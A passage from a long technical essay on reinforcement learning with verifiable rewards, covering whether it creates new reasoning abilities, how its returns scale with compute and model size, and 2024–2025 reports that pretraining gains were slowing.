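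*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines this more directly by taking problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and testing them again during RLVR. ("Overtraining" here refers to the reinforcement learning, not to pretraining on extra tokens.) Some became solvable, both on problems like the training data and on a separate benchmark, while a growing number of other problems stopped being solvable. When training updates used only the problems hardest for the base model, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A falling average can therefore hide gains on some problems, and the choice of training problems affects the balance between gains and losses.

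These results don't prove that the base model had no chance of solving the problems that only the trained model solved. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. It would then have a 23% chance of solving the problem in another 256 attempts, with no training. Training may therefore have produced some of the gains by making rare successes more common.

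On long problems, a more reliable old ability can look almost the same as a new one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves the individual steps, which makes longer chains of reasoning possible. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.7. It succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts (0.7^20) and will most likely fail all of 256 attempts. If training raises the probability to 0.95 per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Measured by pass@256, the model has gained an ability, although it could already do each step most of the time before training.

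Studies of the models' internals also reach different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 patterns of internal activity linked to reasoning that were negligible early in training and clear by the end, and presents this as evidence of new behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changes the model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. These findings are compatible because they concern different internal patterns, but neither shows how much the changes help solve new problems.

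### How much pretraining has to supply

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what data a normal base model was pretrained on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore pretrained their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems. A program generated each problem from a diagram of quantities and operations, so the researchers could set its difficulty by the number of operations and change the story around it, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. An answer counted only if every required step was correct, which ruled out most lucky guesses.

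In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. RLVR then used about 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. The results depended on what the base model could already do:

- **2 to 10 operations.** RLVR improved single-attempt accuracy but not pass@128, whichever training range it used. The base model could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts.
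- **11 to 14 operations.** The base model sometimes succeeded within 128 attempts. Training on this range raised pass@128 here and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost never succeeded.
- **17 to 20 operations.** Training on these problems produced little progress, because the model rarely earned a reward.

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the opposing findings can both be right. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which are well represented in pretraining, while studies that found new abilities often used artificial tasks that are poorly represented. This difference plausibly explains much of the disagreement, but not why longer training made coverage fall.

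Another experiment measured how much the model had to know before RLVR. Pretraining included zoo problems of every difficulty but only the simplest school problems, with two operations. RLVR then trained the model on both kinds of problem at every difficulty. When school problems made up none or 0.1% of pretraining, RLVR failed to extend the skill to them. At 1%, RLVR extended it even to school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

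One percent of this training set is a large amount, about 100 million tokens. It is not a general threshold, because in a separate test 0.1% was enough when the school problems covered every difficulty. In that test, the model improved on the school problems even when RLVR used only zoo problems. The result is stronger evidence that the model needs some prior exposure than that it needs any particular percentage.

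Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of harder problems in pretraining, then gave every model the same RLVR on problems with 11 to 14 operations. More hard problems in pretraining always led to a better final model. The gain from RLVR was largest with a moderate share of about 20%, where it raised pass@128 on the hardest problems by more than 22 points. The gain was smaller when pretraining covered those problems more fully. Pretraining and reinforcement learning were therefore complements while the base model was weak and became partial substitutes as it improved, the same pattern as in the arithmetic of repeated attempts.

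The study also compared RLVR with mid-training, an intermediate stage in which the model continues to predict tokens, but on data closer to the target problems. When the two stages shared a fixed compute budget, using most of it for mid-training and then a little for RLVR gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations. A larger share of RLVR worked better on harder problems, and at the larger budgets, RLVR alone gave the best pass@128 on the hardest ones.

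### Combining skills the model already has

If RLVR can combine familiar skills in new ways, the base model needs to supply only the individual skills. The evidence depends heavily on the training problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, models trained on two separate skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases could not solve problems that required both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

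*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports more encouraging results with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RLVR, models could solve problems with more numbers than those in training, and could handle expressions with unfamiliar structures, although some structures remained difficult.

Two papers help explain the difference. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems in which each result feeds into the next. RLVR helped substantially when earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but not at all when it had included only single problems. According to the paper, this conflicts with an earlier study in which knowing the single skills was enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found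 that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

*Composition-RL* (2026) measured the benefit on larger models. It joined pairs of existing problems for RLVR and then tested chains of three:

| Parameters | RLVR on single problems | RLVR on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
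| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

When trained on joined pairs of problems, the 4-billion-parameter model almost matched the 14-billion-parameter model trained on single problems. Better reinforcement learning replaced a larger model here, but the test closely resembled the new training problems. The scores are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the models could already solve these chains occasionally.

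### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can get around the limits of a small base model because the solutions come from a stronger one. According to Wen and colleagues, DeepSeek found that applying R1-Zero's reinforcement learning method directly to a 32-billion-parameter base model did not work well, while distilling R1 into a model of that size was very effective.

Later work narrowed the gap but did not remove the general problem. The DAPO paper, which introduced an open training method, reported that direct RLVR on Qwen2.5-32B reached a single-attempt AIME score of about 50%, better than DeepSeek's result with the same base model. Wen and colleagues reached about 44% when they repeated the training. R1-Zero, which used a much larger base model, had reached 77.9%.

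Yue and colleagues found the same contrast in coverage when they compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by RLVR and one distilled from R1. The distilled model's pass@k was clearly above the base model's at every k they tested, so it had gained the ability to solve more problems as well as greater reliability.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its method selects problems near or beyond the limit of what the base model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher for those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The gains show that a model can exceed its original limits, but some of the information it needed to do so came from the teacher.

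The most reliable way to get strong reasoning in small models has involved a stronger model at some stage of training. This makes a large pretraining run more valuable, because many smaller models can benefit from its results.

DeepSeek's comparison doesn't show that the stronger model must use more parameters per token. R1's base model is far larger in total than the 32-billion-parameter model, but it uses only slightly more parameters per token. The two also differ in pretraining data and in the amount of reinforcement learning, so better data or longer training might achieve what a larger base model did. R1 itself didn't learn most of its reasoning ability from a teacher model, apart from whatever its pretraining data contained, so distillation doesn't explain how reinforcement learning improved a strong base model.

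### From small open models to frontier runs

Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, because RLVR is expensive. Many training runs were also short. The longest in Yue and colleagues' table used about 460,000 answers, compared with roughly 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Extra training could make coverage fall further, as it did in that table, or give the model time to find rare solutions, as ProRL's developers hoped. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting the results of a much larger run.

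The toy models also had far more reinforcement learning relative to their pretraining than R1-Zero did. By Zhang and colleagues' conversion, 200,000 RLVR samples use about as much compute as pretraining on 4.2 billion tokens, or 42% of their pretraining run. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the same conversion would put its reinforcement learning at about 0.6% of pretraining. The toy models' gains of 42 or 60 points are therefore a poor guide to what a frontier developer should expect.

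Reinforcement learning's need for occasional success should carry over better to frontier models, since it follows from the training method at any model size. But frontier developers can make success more likely by creating intermediate problems, rewarding individual steps or letting a model act and receive feedback several times before it finishes. Yue and colleagues suggest that training over several rounds of action and feedback might produce abilities that their single-answer experiments could not. A direct test would sample a frontier model and its base model hundreds of times on the same new problems and check the reasoning. Outsiders usually can't run this test because most frontier developers don't release their base models.

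## How returns to reinforcement learning change with compute and model size

Doing more reinforcement learning makes the training run larger, whether it creates new abilities or makes existing ones reliable. In the first reasoning models, this stage used little compute compared with pretraining. Its compute has since grown much faster than pretraining's, so it matters how much each further increase improves performance and whether larger base models improve more.

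### Why each update is expensive

Pretraining corrects a model's prediction of every token, whereas in RLVR the model must generate a whole attempt to get a single right-or-wrong score. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each for a standard update. An attempt could run to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution, so one update could require about 11 million generated tokens to produce 768 scores. Pretraining on the same number of tokens would have corrected about 11 million predictions.

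Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. A verdict on a finished solution is worth more than a correction to one word, because the developer wants the model to solve the problem. But many verdicts teach the model nothing, because its attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail.

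Each token also takes about a third more arithmetic than in pretraining, because the model has to generate it before learning from it. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the compute for scoring the attempts as well, which can be considerable when another model judges them.

Chips are also less efficient at generating text, which reinforcement learning requires, than at pretraining. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs chips at 5 to 20% of their peak speed and pretraining at 15 to 35%. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining. If it used about 0.6% of the pretraining FLOP, as estimated earlier, each chip-hour did roughly a sixth as much arithmetic as in pretraining. When a company reports using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining,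 it therefore matters whether the company is counting chip-hours or FLOP.

### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out whether the results of reinforcement learning are predictable. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the average success rate of single attempts at 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of the training. The success rate R after compute C followed an S-shaped curve:

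R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula gives these shares of the total gain:

| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the gain if B = 1 | Share of the gain if B = 2 |
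|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Near the midpoint of the curve, each tenfold increase in compute improves performance a great deal, and the curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic axis. Further along, another tenfold increase adds almost nothing.

In their main test, Khatri and colleagues used ScaleRL, their combination of methods, to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 chip-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the rest of the run. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. These predictions can help a developer decide whether to continue a run. But they extend compute by factors of only about two and three, while arguments about the future of reinforcement learning often involve factors of thousands.

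The ceiling also applies only to one model, one set of problems and one training method. When Khatri and colleagues reduced rounding error by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, the fitted ceiling of their early method rose from 52% to 61%. Raising the maximum length of an attempt from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, so a model that can use more inference compute per question also gets more from its training. Some methods that looked better with little training compute had lower ceilings and fell behind as compute increased.

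Scout, a base model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its fitted ceiling was much higher. The two models differ in design as well as size, so size may not explain the whole difference.

The comparison also leaves out pretraining. When reinforcement learning takes 3.75% as many chip-hours as pretraining, cutting it by five-sixths saves only about 3% of pretraining chip-hours, which is too little to offset the extra pretraining a much larger base model needs. A developer would then choose the larger model for its higher performance ceiling. If the two stages took about the same number of chip-hours, the saving would also be a serious reason to choose it.

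### What a better base model adds

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, isolated size better by staying within one family, Qwen2.5, with seven models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained them on over 50,000 mathematics problems and measured L, the share of test problems that a model got wrong. For a model with N parameters and compute C:

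log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) is the learning efficiency. Ten times the compute cuts errors by about 21% if k is 0.1 and 37% if it is 0.2. Larger models had a higher k, so they gained more from the same increase in reinforcement learning, which makes model size and reinforcement learning complements by this measure.

The advantage shrinks with size, however. A model with N₀ parameters has half the maximum efficiency, and one with nine times as many has 90% of it. Tan and colleagues saw the gains flatten beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at first, because the smaller model completed more training steps. Only one of their Qwen models has more than 32 billion parameters, so the evidence for where the flattening begins is weak. The same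 formula also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

When problems were scarce, Tan and colleagues could reuse each one up to 25 times without clearly hurting performance, but the models overfitted when each was reused 100 times. The models improved mostly in mathematics. Their scores in programming and general science barely rose, and the larger models got worse at a set of logic puzzles. A curve fitted to mathematics scores therefore can't predict how much a general-purpose model will gain.

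Under this formula, errors keep falling towards zero, while the curve of Khatri and colleagues levels off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derive both a log-linear and an S-shaped law as local approximations of the same learning process. How reliably their fitted curves predicted later training varied with the training problems and the benchmark. A good fit to the early part of a run is not enough to choose between the two forms.

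#### Varying pretraining and reinforcement learning together

None of these studies varied the amount of pretraining systematically. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did so with chess, where small models can learn something useful and a program can check every move. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and applied RLVR on chess puzzles. Their fitted law for the success rate of one attempt is:

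R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L_pt is the pretraining loss, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref a fixed reference amount of that compute. A lower pretraining loss therefore gives a higher score at C_ref. The slope g, the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C_RL, grows with the number of pretraining tokens and more weakly with model size.

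Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the total is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, since a weak model learns little from puzzles it can't solve. As the total grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, though most of the compute should still go to pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share rose from 5% to 32%. In the frontier calculated from the fitted law, it rose from about 20% when the best model had 50 million parameters to 28% when it had 680 million.

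These shares apply to a single attempt. When a model had 16 attempts and needed one success, reinforcement learning added little to the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Yue and colleagues had found a similar contrast in mathematics.

This comes close to the clean test that the equal-compute experiments on reasoning models lacked, but it is about chess. Shen and colleagues repeated part of it with 1-billion-parameter language models pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Again, the versions with more pretraining improved faster during RLVR and scored higher after it. That is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish how best to divide compute for a frontier model. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pretraining the largest share, but in its calculations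 the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as total compute grows.

#### More attempts or a larger model

A developer with more compute for reinforcement learning can use it for more problems, more attempts at each problem or more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, compared these options in experiments that took about 120,000 chip-hours. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget, then levelled off. In one set of experiments, they tried up to 2,048 attempts per problem, but 512 remained the best choice. They expected such a limit because the base model and the problems stayed the same. Past that point, a developer needs a better model or new problems to make use of more compute.

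Google DeepMind's experiments with video games also support this. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents without pretraining and found that the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.43 or 0.44, so ten times the compute called for a model about 2.7 times as large. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 to 241 Elo points, enough to outperform the agent trained with a tenth as much in nearly four out of five comparisons.

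The game scores were much harder to extrapolate than Elo. In one of the two games, the best model size temporarily fell as compute increased, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every task has a scaling law. But if larger budgets for reinforcement learning from scratch work best with larger models, a fixed base model will probably become too small as its reinforcement learning budget grows.

### How fast frontier developers have scaled it

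At the launch of o3, OpenAI showed a chart that plots AIME scores against training compute and puts o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis included. In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), Epoch AI argues that it must include only reinforcement learning, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scored about 25%, which would be implausible if the figure included pretraining.

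SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base model. If so, OpenAI's flagship models improved for about 18 months through post-training of the same base model.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further with Grok 4 in July 2025. According to Ord, its launch video included a chart in which the bar for reinforcement learning was about as large as the one for pretraining. That is a bigger share than the 20 to 28% that was best in the chess experiments. xAI may have had better problems or different goals, or it may simply have passed the most efficient split.

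Epoch's forecast followed from the difference between the growth rates. Going from o1 to o3, reinforcement learning compute had grown tenfold in about four months, while the compute of the largest training runs grew about fourfold per year. Reinforcement learning could grow at the faster rate only while it was a small part of the total:

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Increase in total training compute if it grows tenfold |
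|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Epoch expected the compute used for reinforcement learning to catch up with total training compute within about a year, after which it could grow only about as fast as the total. Progress in reasoning models might then slow too. Epoch also mentioned that developers could run out of suitable problems, and that the main run might cost much less than the experiments needed to prepare it.

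Epoch's starting point may be too high. It estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20% as much as its pretraining, and generated 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero imply at most about 210 billion tokens, even if all 5.3 million answers reached the maximum length. If R1's own reinforcement learning was of similar size, Epoch's estimate was too high by a factor of about ten or more. Other models used even less relative to their pretraining, under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, though both had also learned from the outputs of other reasoning models. A lower starting point leaves room for about one more tenfold increase. At the growth rate Epoch assumed, that would delay the point where reinforcement learning catches up with overall training compute by three to five months.

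As of October 2026, the forecast about compute looks broadly right, although public evidence is sparse. If xAI's chart is accurate, Grok 4 reached the meeting point within months. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog, reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model. This report is second-hand and concerns a specialized model, so it is weak evidence about the largest developers.

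Progress has not slowed. Epoch AI finds that the best models have advanced by a steady 14 points per year on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, since the first reasoning models in September 2024. That doesn't prove that returns to reinforcement learning have held up, because the index also reflects better pretraining, better methods and longer reasoning. Total compute has also kept growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their compute faster than the world's total has grown, which they may not be able to do for more than a few years. The limit that Epoch described in 2025 therefore remains, but it restricts growth less while total compute is growing quickly.

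### Ord's calculation from OpenAI's charts

Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns once the compute it uses is no longer small compared with pretraining. His evidence comes mainly from the two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. He reads each horizontal axis as covering a 100-fold increase in compute. Over that range, AIME accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning compute and from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute.

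On a logarithmic axis, a 100-fold increase in compute is two tenfold steps, so each step adds 60 / 2 = 30 percentage points for inference and 33 / 2 = 16.5 for reinforcement learning. Going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 60 / 16.5 = 3.6 steps, or about 4,300 times as much compute. Ord gives 10,000 because he treats the slope for reinforcement learning as exactly half that for inference.

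Ord's second source is OpenAI's chart for o3, from which he reads a rise from 26% to 88% as compute increases by a factor of 10,000. The table shows how much the answer depends on such readings. Its last row uses a hypothetical reading of the o1 chart that differs from Ord's by three or four points at each end.

| Reading | Gain per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
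|---|---|---|
| o1 chart, 33% to 66% over 100 times | 16.5 points | 4,300 times |
| o3 chart, 26% to 88% over 10,000 times | 15.5 points | 7,400 times |
| Exactly half the slope for inference | 15 points | 10,000 times |
| o1 chart, if really 30% to 70% over 100 times | 20 points | 1,000 times |

The factor of 10,000 is thus an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. The smaller exchange rate varies less across Ord's readings, in which ten times more reinforcement learning is worth 3.3 to 3.5 times more inference compute, close to his rounded figure of 3. He finds support in other OpenAI charts, where o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 about three times as many as GPT-5. But these models may differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning, and the comparison with GPT-5 assumes another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning that OpenAI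 has not confirmed.

Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He uses an estimate from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson that matching the gain from one step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Because reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does, he squares that number and concludes that the same gain takes about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

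This figure is much weaker. Jones's board-game programs needed about 15 times more search to make up for ten times less training. That implies 225 times more search for 100 times less training, which gives about 50,000 when squared. Villalobos and Atkinson expected reasoning tasks to need 100 to 1,000 times more inference, which gives 10,000 to a million when squared. None of these rates came from a reasoning model.

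Ord's argument about the compute required doesn't depend on the figure of a million. The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because they started from so little, but at Grok 4's level another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that level and might have room for one more tenfold increase that added little to the total. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a later version of the essay, allows for a further increase of 10 or 100 times.

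### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that for tasks a model can already solve, more inference compute is often a better use of resources than more reinforcement learning. It also agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs. But it disputes the size of Ord's number, and also whether the cost of long answers will last.

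Epoch objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the o1 charts' horizontal axes, but the later version of Ord's essay includes a copy with relative numbers, which confirms the factor of 100. Ord is still drawing slopes through a handful of points from one company and one competition, and outsiders still don't know what else changed between the points. If part of the gain in the training chart came from longer answers, the return to reinforcement learning alone would be even lower than he says.

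Epoch also objects that a better algorithm can change the slope. It reads the charts by Khatri and colleagues as showing that ScaleRL improves more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. In Ord's calculation, doubling the slope from 15 to 30 points per tenfold increase would cut the required increase in compute from 10,000 times to 100 times. Epoch adds that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at the time of o1 and o3, when it was a small part of the cost, and has probably made it more efficient since.

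That is plausible, but the ScaleRL runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, as Epoch says, and they don't show how much frontier methods have improved. A steeper slope also brings a model to its ceiling sooner. If the curve of Khatri and colleagues is right, neither Ord's exchange rate nor a more favourable one can hold for a single base model over factors of thousands in compute, because the gains run out first. To get further gains, a developer would have to change the model, the problems or the training method. In the experiments with Scout, Qwen2.5 and chess, reinforcement learning worked better with a stronger base model.

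## Reports in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining was slowing

Reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model, so reasoning models still depend on pretraining. In November 2024, three news organisations reported within about a week of each other that pretraining was producing smaller gains than the largest developers had hoped for. Most of the information came from anonymous sources.

### What the reports claimed

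The Information, a technology news site, published the first report, which was about Orion, the model OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Hu and Tong (2024) followed at Reuters with *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, for which they interviewed Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. Bloomberg's report, which NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, also covered Google and Anthropic.

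| Claim | Outlet | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Orion improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 | The Information | OpenAI employees, anonymous |
| Orion missed OpenAI's performance target | Bloomberg, via NDTV | Two people, anonymous |
| Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations | Bloomberg, via NDTV | Three people, anonymous |
| Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost called for | Bloomberg, via NDTV | One person, anonymous |
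| Major laboratories had met delays and disappointing results | Reuters (Hu and Tong) | Three people, anonymous |
| Results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued | Reuters (Hu and Tong) | Sutskever, on the record but paraphrased |

The three reports may not be independent, because the same people may have spoken to more than one outlet. None of the reports included a benchmark score or a loss. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters and Bloomberg, and a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was pleased with Gemini's progress. Anthropic did not release a model called Claude 3.5 Opus, which fits Bloomberg's account but doesn't prove the reason Bloomberg gave.

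Commentators often treated the reports as evidence for a single claim, that scaling had hit a wall. But there are four different claims here:

- **The scaling laws had failed.** Larger runs no longer lowered the loss as the formulas predict.
- **The gains no longer justified the cost.** Larger runs still produced better models, but not by enough to pay for training and running them.
- **Data or chips had run short.** Developers would have trained larger models if they had had the text or the hardware.
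- **Reasoning training gave a better return for the moment.** Pretraining still worked, but the same money achieved more elsewhere.

If the first claim is right, there is little point in larger pretraining runs. Under the other three, the slowdown could be a pause that ends when costs fall, data centres open or the easy gains from reasoning run out.

### Whether the scaling laws still held

The comparison in The Information's report is a poor test of the scaling laws, because Orion's increase in compute was much smaller than GPT-4's. OpenAI's convention was to use 100 times more compute for each whole number in the GPT series. In a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5's pretraining, which Glenn Lockwood quotes in his notes, OpenAI staff described the model as a tenfold step.

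Public estimates put GPT-3's training compute at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and GPT-4's at about 2.5 × 10^25, about 80 times as much. If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold increase should give about half the improvement of an 80-fold one. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of the news reports, says that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. If the full run used ten times GPT-4's compute, Orion would have used about 2.5 times GPT-4's compute by then. The rest of the run would multiply that by only four, which should give about a third of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

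One figure from OpenAI complicates this argument. OpenAI (2025) wrote in GPT-4.5's system card, the safety document published with the model, that it improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10 times. If each FLOP achieved ten times as much and the run was also ten times larger, the improvement should have been bigger than it was. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it measured efficiency, and GPT-4 had also benefited from better methods than GPT-3.

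An outside test suggests that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as its compute would predict. In the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend of benchmark scores against pretraining compute to eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months, so their training methods probably differed little. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend. But its post-training was newer than Llama's and may have raised its scores, so the test can't isolate the effect of pretraining. Its compute figure is also an estimate.

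OpenAI's own results, in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), compare the model, which had no reasoning training, with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
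| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark listed, which is evidence against the idea that a larger run had stopped helping. It also beat o3-mini by a wide margin on factual questions, where a chain of thought can't supply a fact the model never learned. But o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 by more than 50 points on AIME.

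In the discussion Lockwood quotes, OpenAI's staff said on the record that the loss of GPT models on unseen text still fell predictably, and they attributed GPT-4.5's better common sense to its lower loss. They had seen the figures, but they were describing their own work and gave no numbers.

Sutskever's remark is the strongest testimony on the other side, but "plateaued" is Reuters' word. In his direct quotations, he said only that the age of scaling had given way to one of discovery and that it mattered to scale "the right thing". His later explanation was about data rather than a failure of the scaling laws.

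### Whether the gains were worth the cost

Scaling laws predict diminishing returns from pretraining. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, made this point in a Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, saying that each equal gain in intelligence takes an exponential increase in compute. Yet most accounts of the period treat diminishing returns as a discovery. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) stated on release day, as settled background, that pretraining had begun to offer them. Diminishing returns were expected, but whether the next gain is worth its cost can change.

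There is good evidence that OpenAI decided GPT-4.5 wasn't worth its cost. The company charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices Lockwood lists for GPT-4o. In the announcement, OpenAI called the model very compute-intensive and said it was not a replacement for GPT-4o. About six weeks later, the company announced that it would withdraw the model from developers. In the system card, OpenAI had also described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" because it performed below o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities.

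Reasoning models gave customers a cheaper way to get better mathematics and programming, so these facts don't show what GPT-4.5 would have been worth without them. The blogger tmychow puts o3-mini's price at about a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's. GPT-4.5 also arrived after two years of smaller improvements to GPT-4, which made the benefit of the larger run hard to see.

Future costs worried people inside the companies too. According to Garrison Lovely in The Obsolete Newsletter, Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, asked an audience in October 2024 whether anyone would really train models costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Brown expected scaling to break down at some point because of the expense, so his on-the-record remarks concern money rather than the loss curve.

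### Whether data had run short

In December 2024, Sutskever said at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that pretraining "as we know it" would end because compute was growing while data was not (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, Reuters). He said there is "but one internet". The Decoder reports that he compared training data to fossil fuel.

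A shortage of text could stop progress even if the Chinchilla formula holds. If the number of tokens D can't grow, the error term B/D^β stays the same, however many parameters the developer adds. At the Chinchilla proportions, a run with ten times the compute needs about 3.2 times as many tokens. GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, so a run with 10 times its compute would need about 41 trillion, and one with 100 times its compute would need about 130 trillion.

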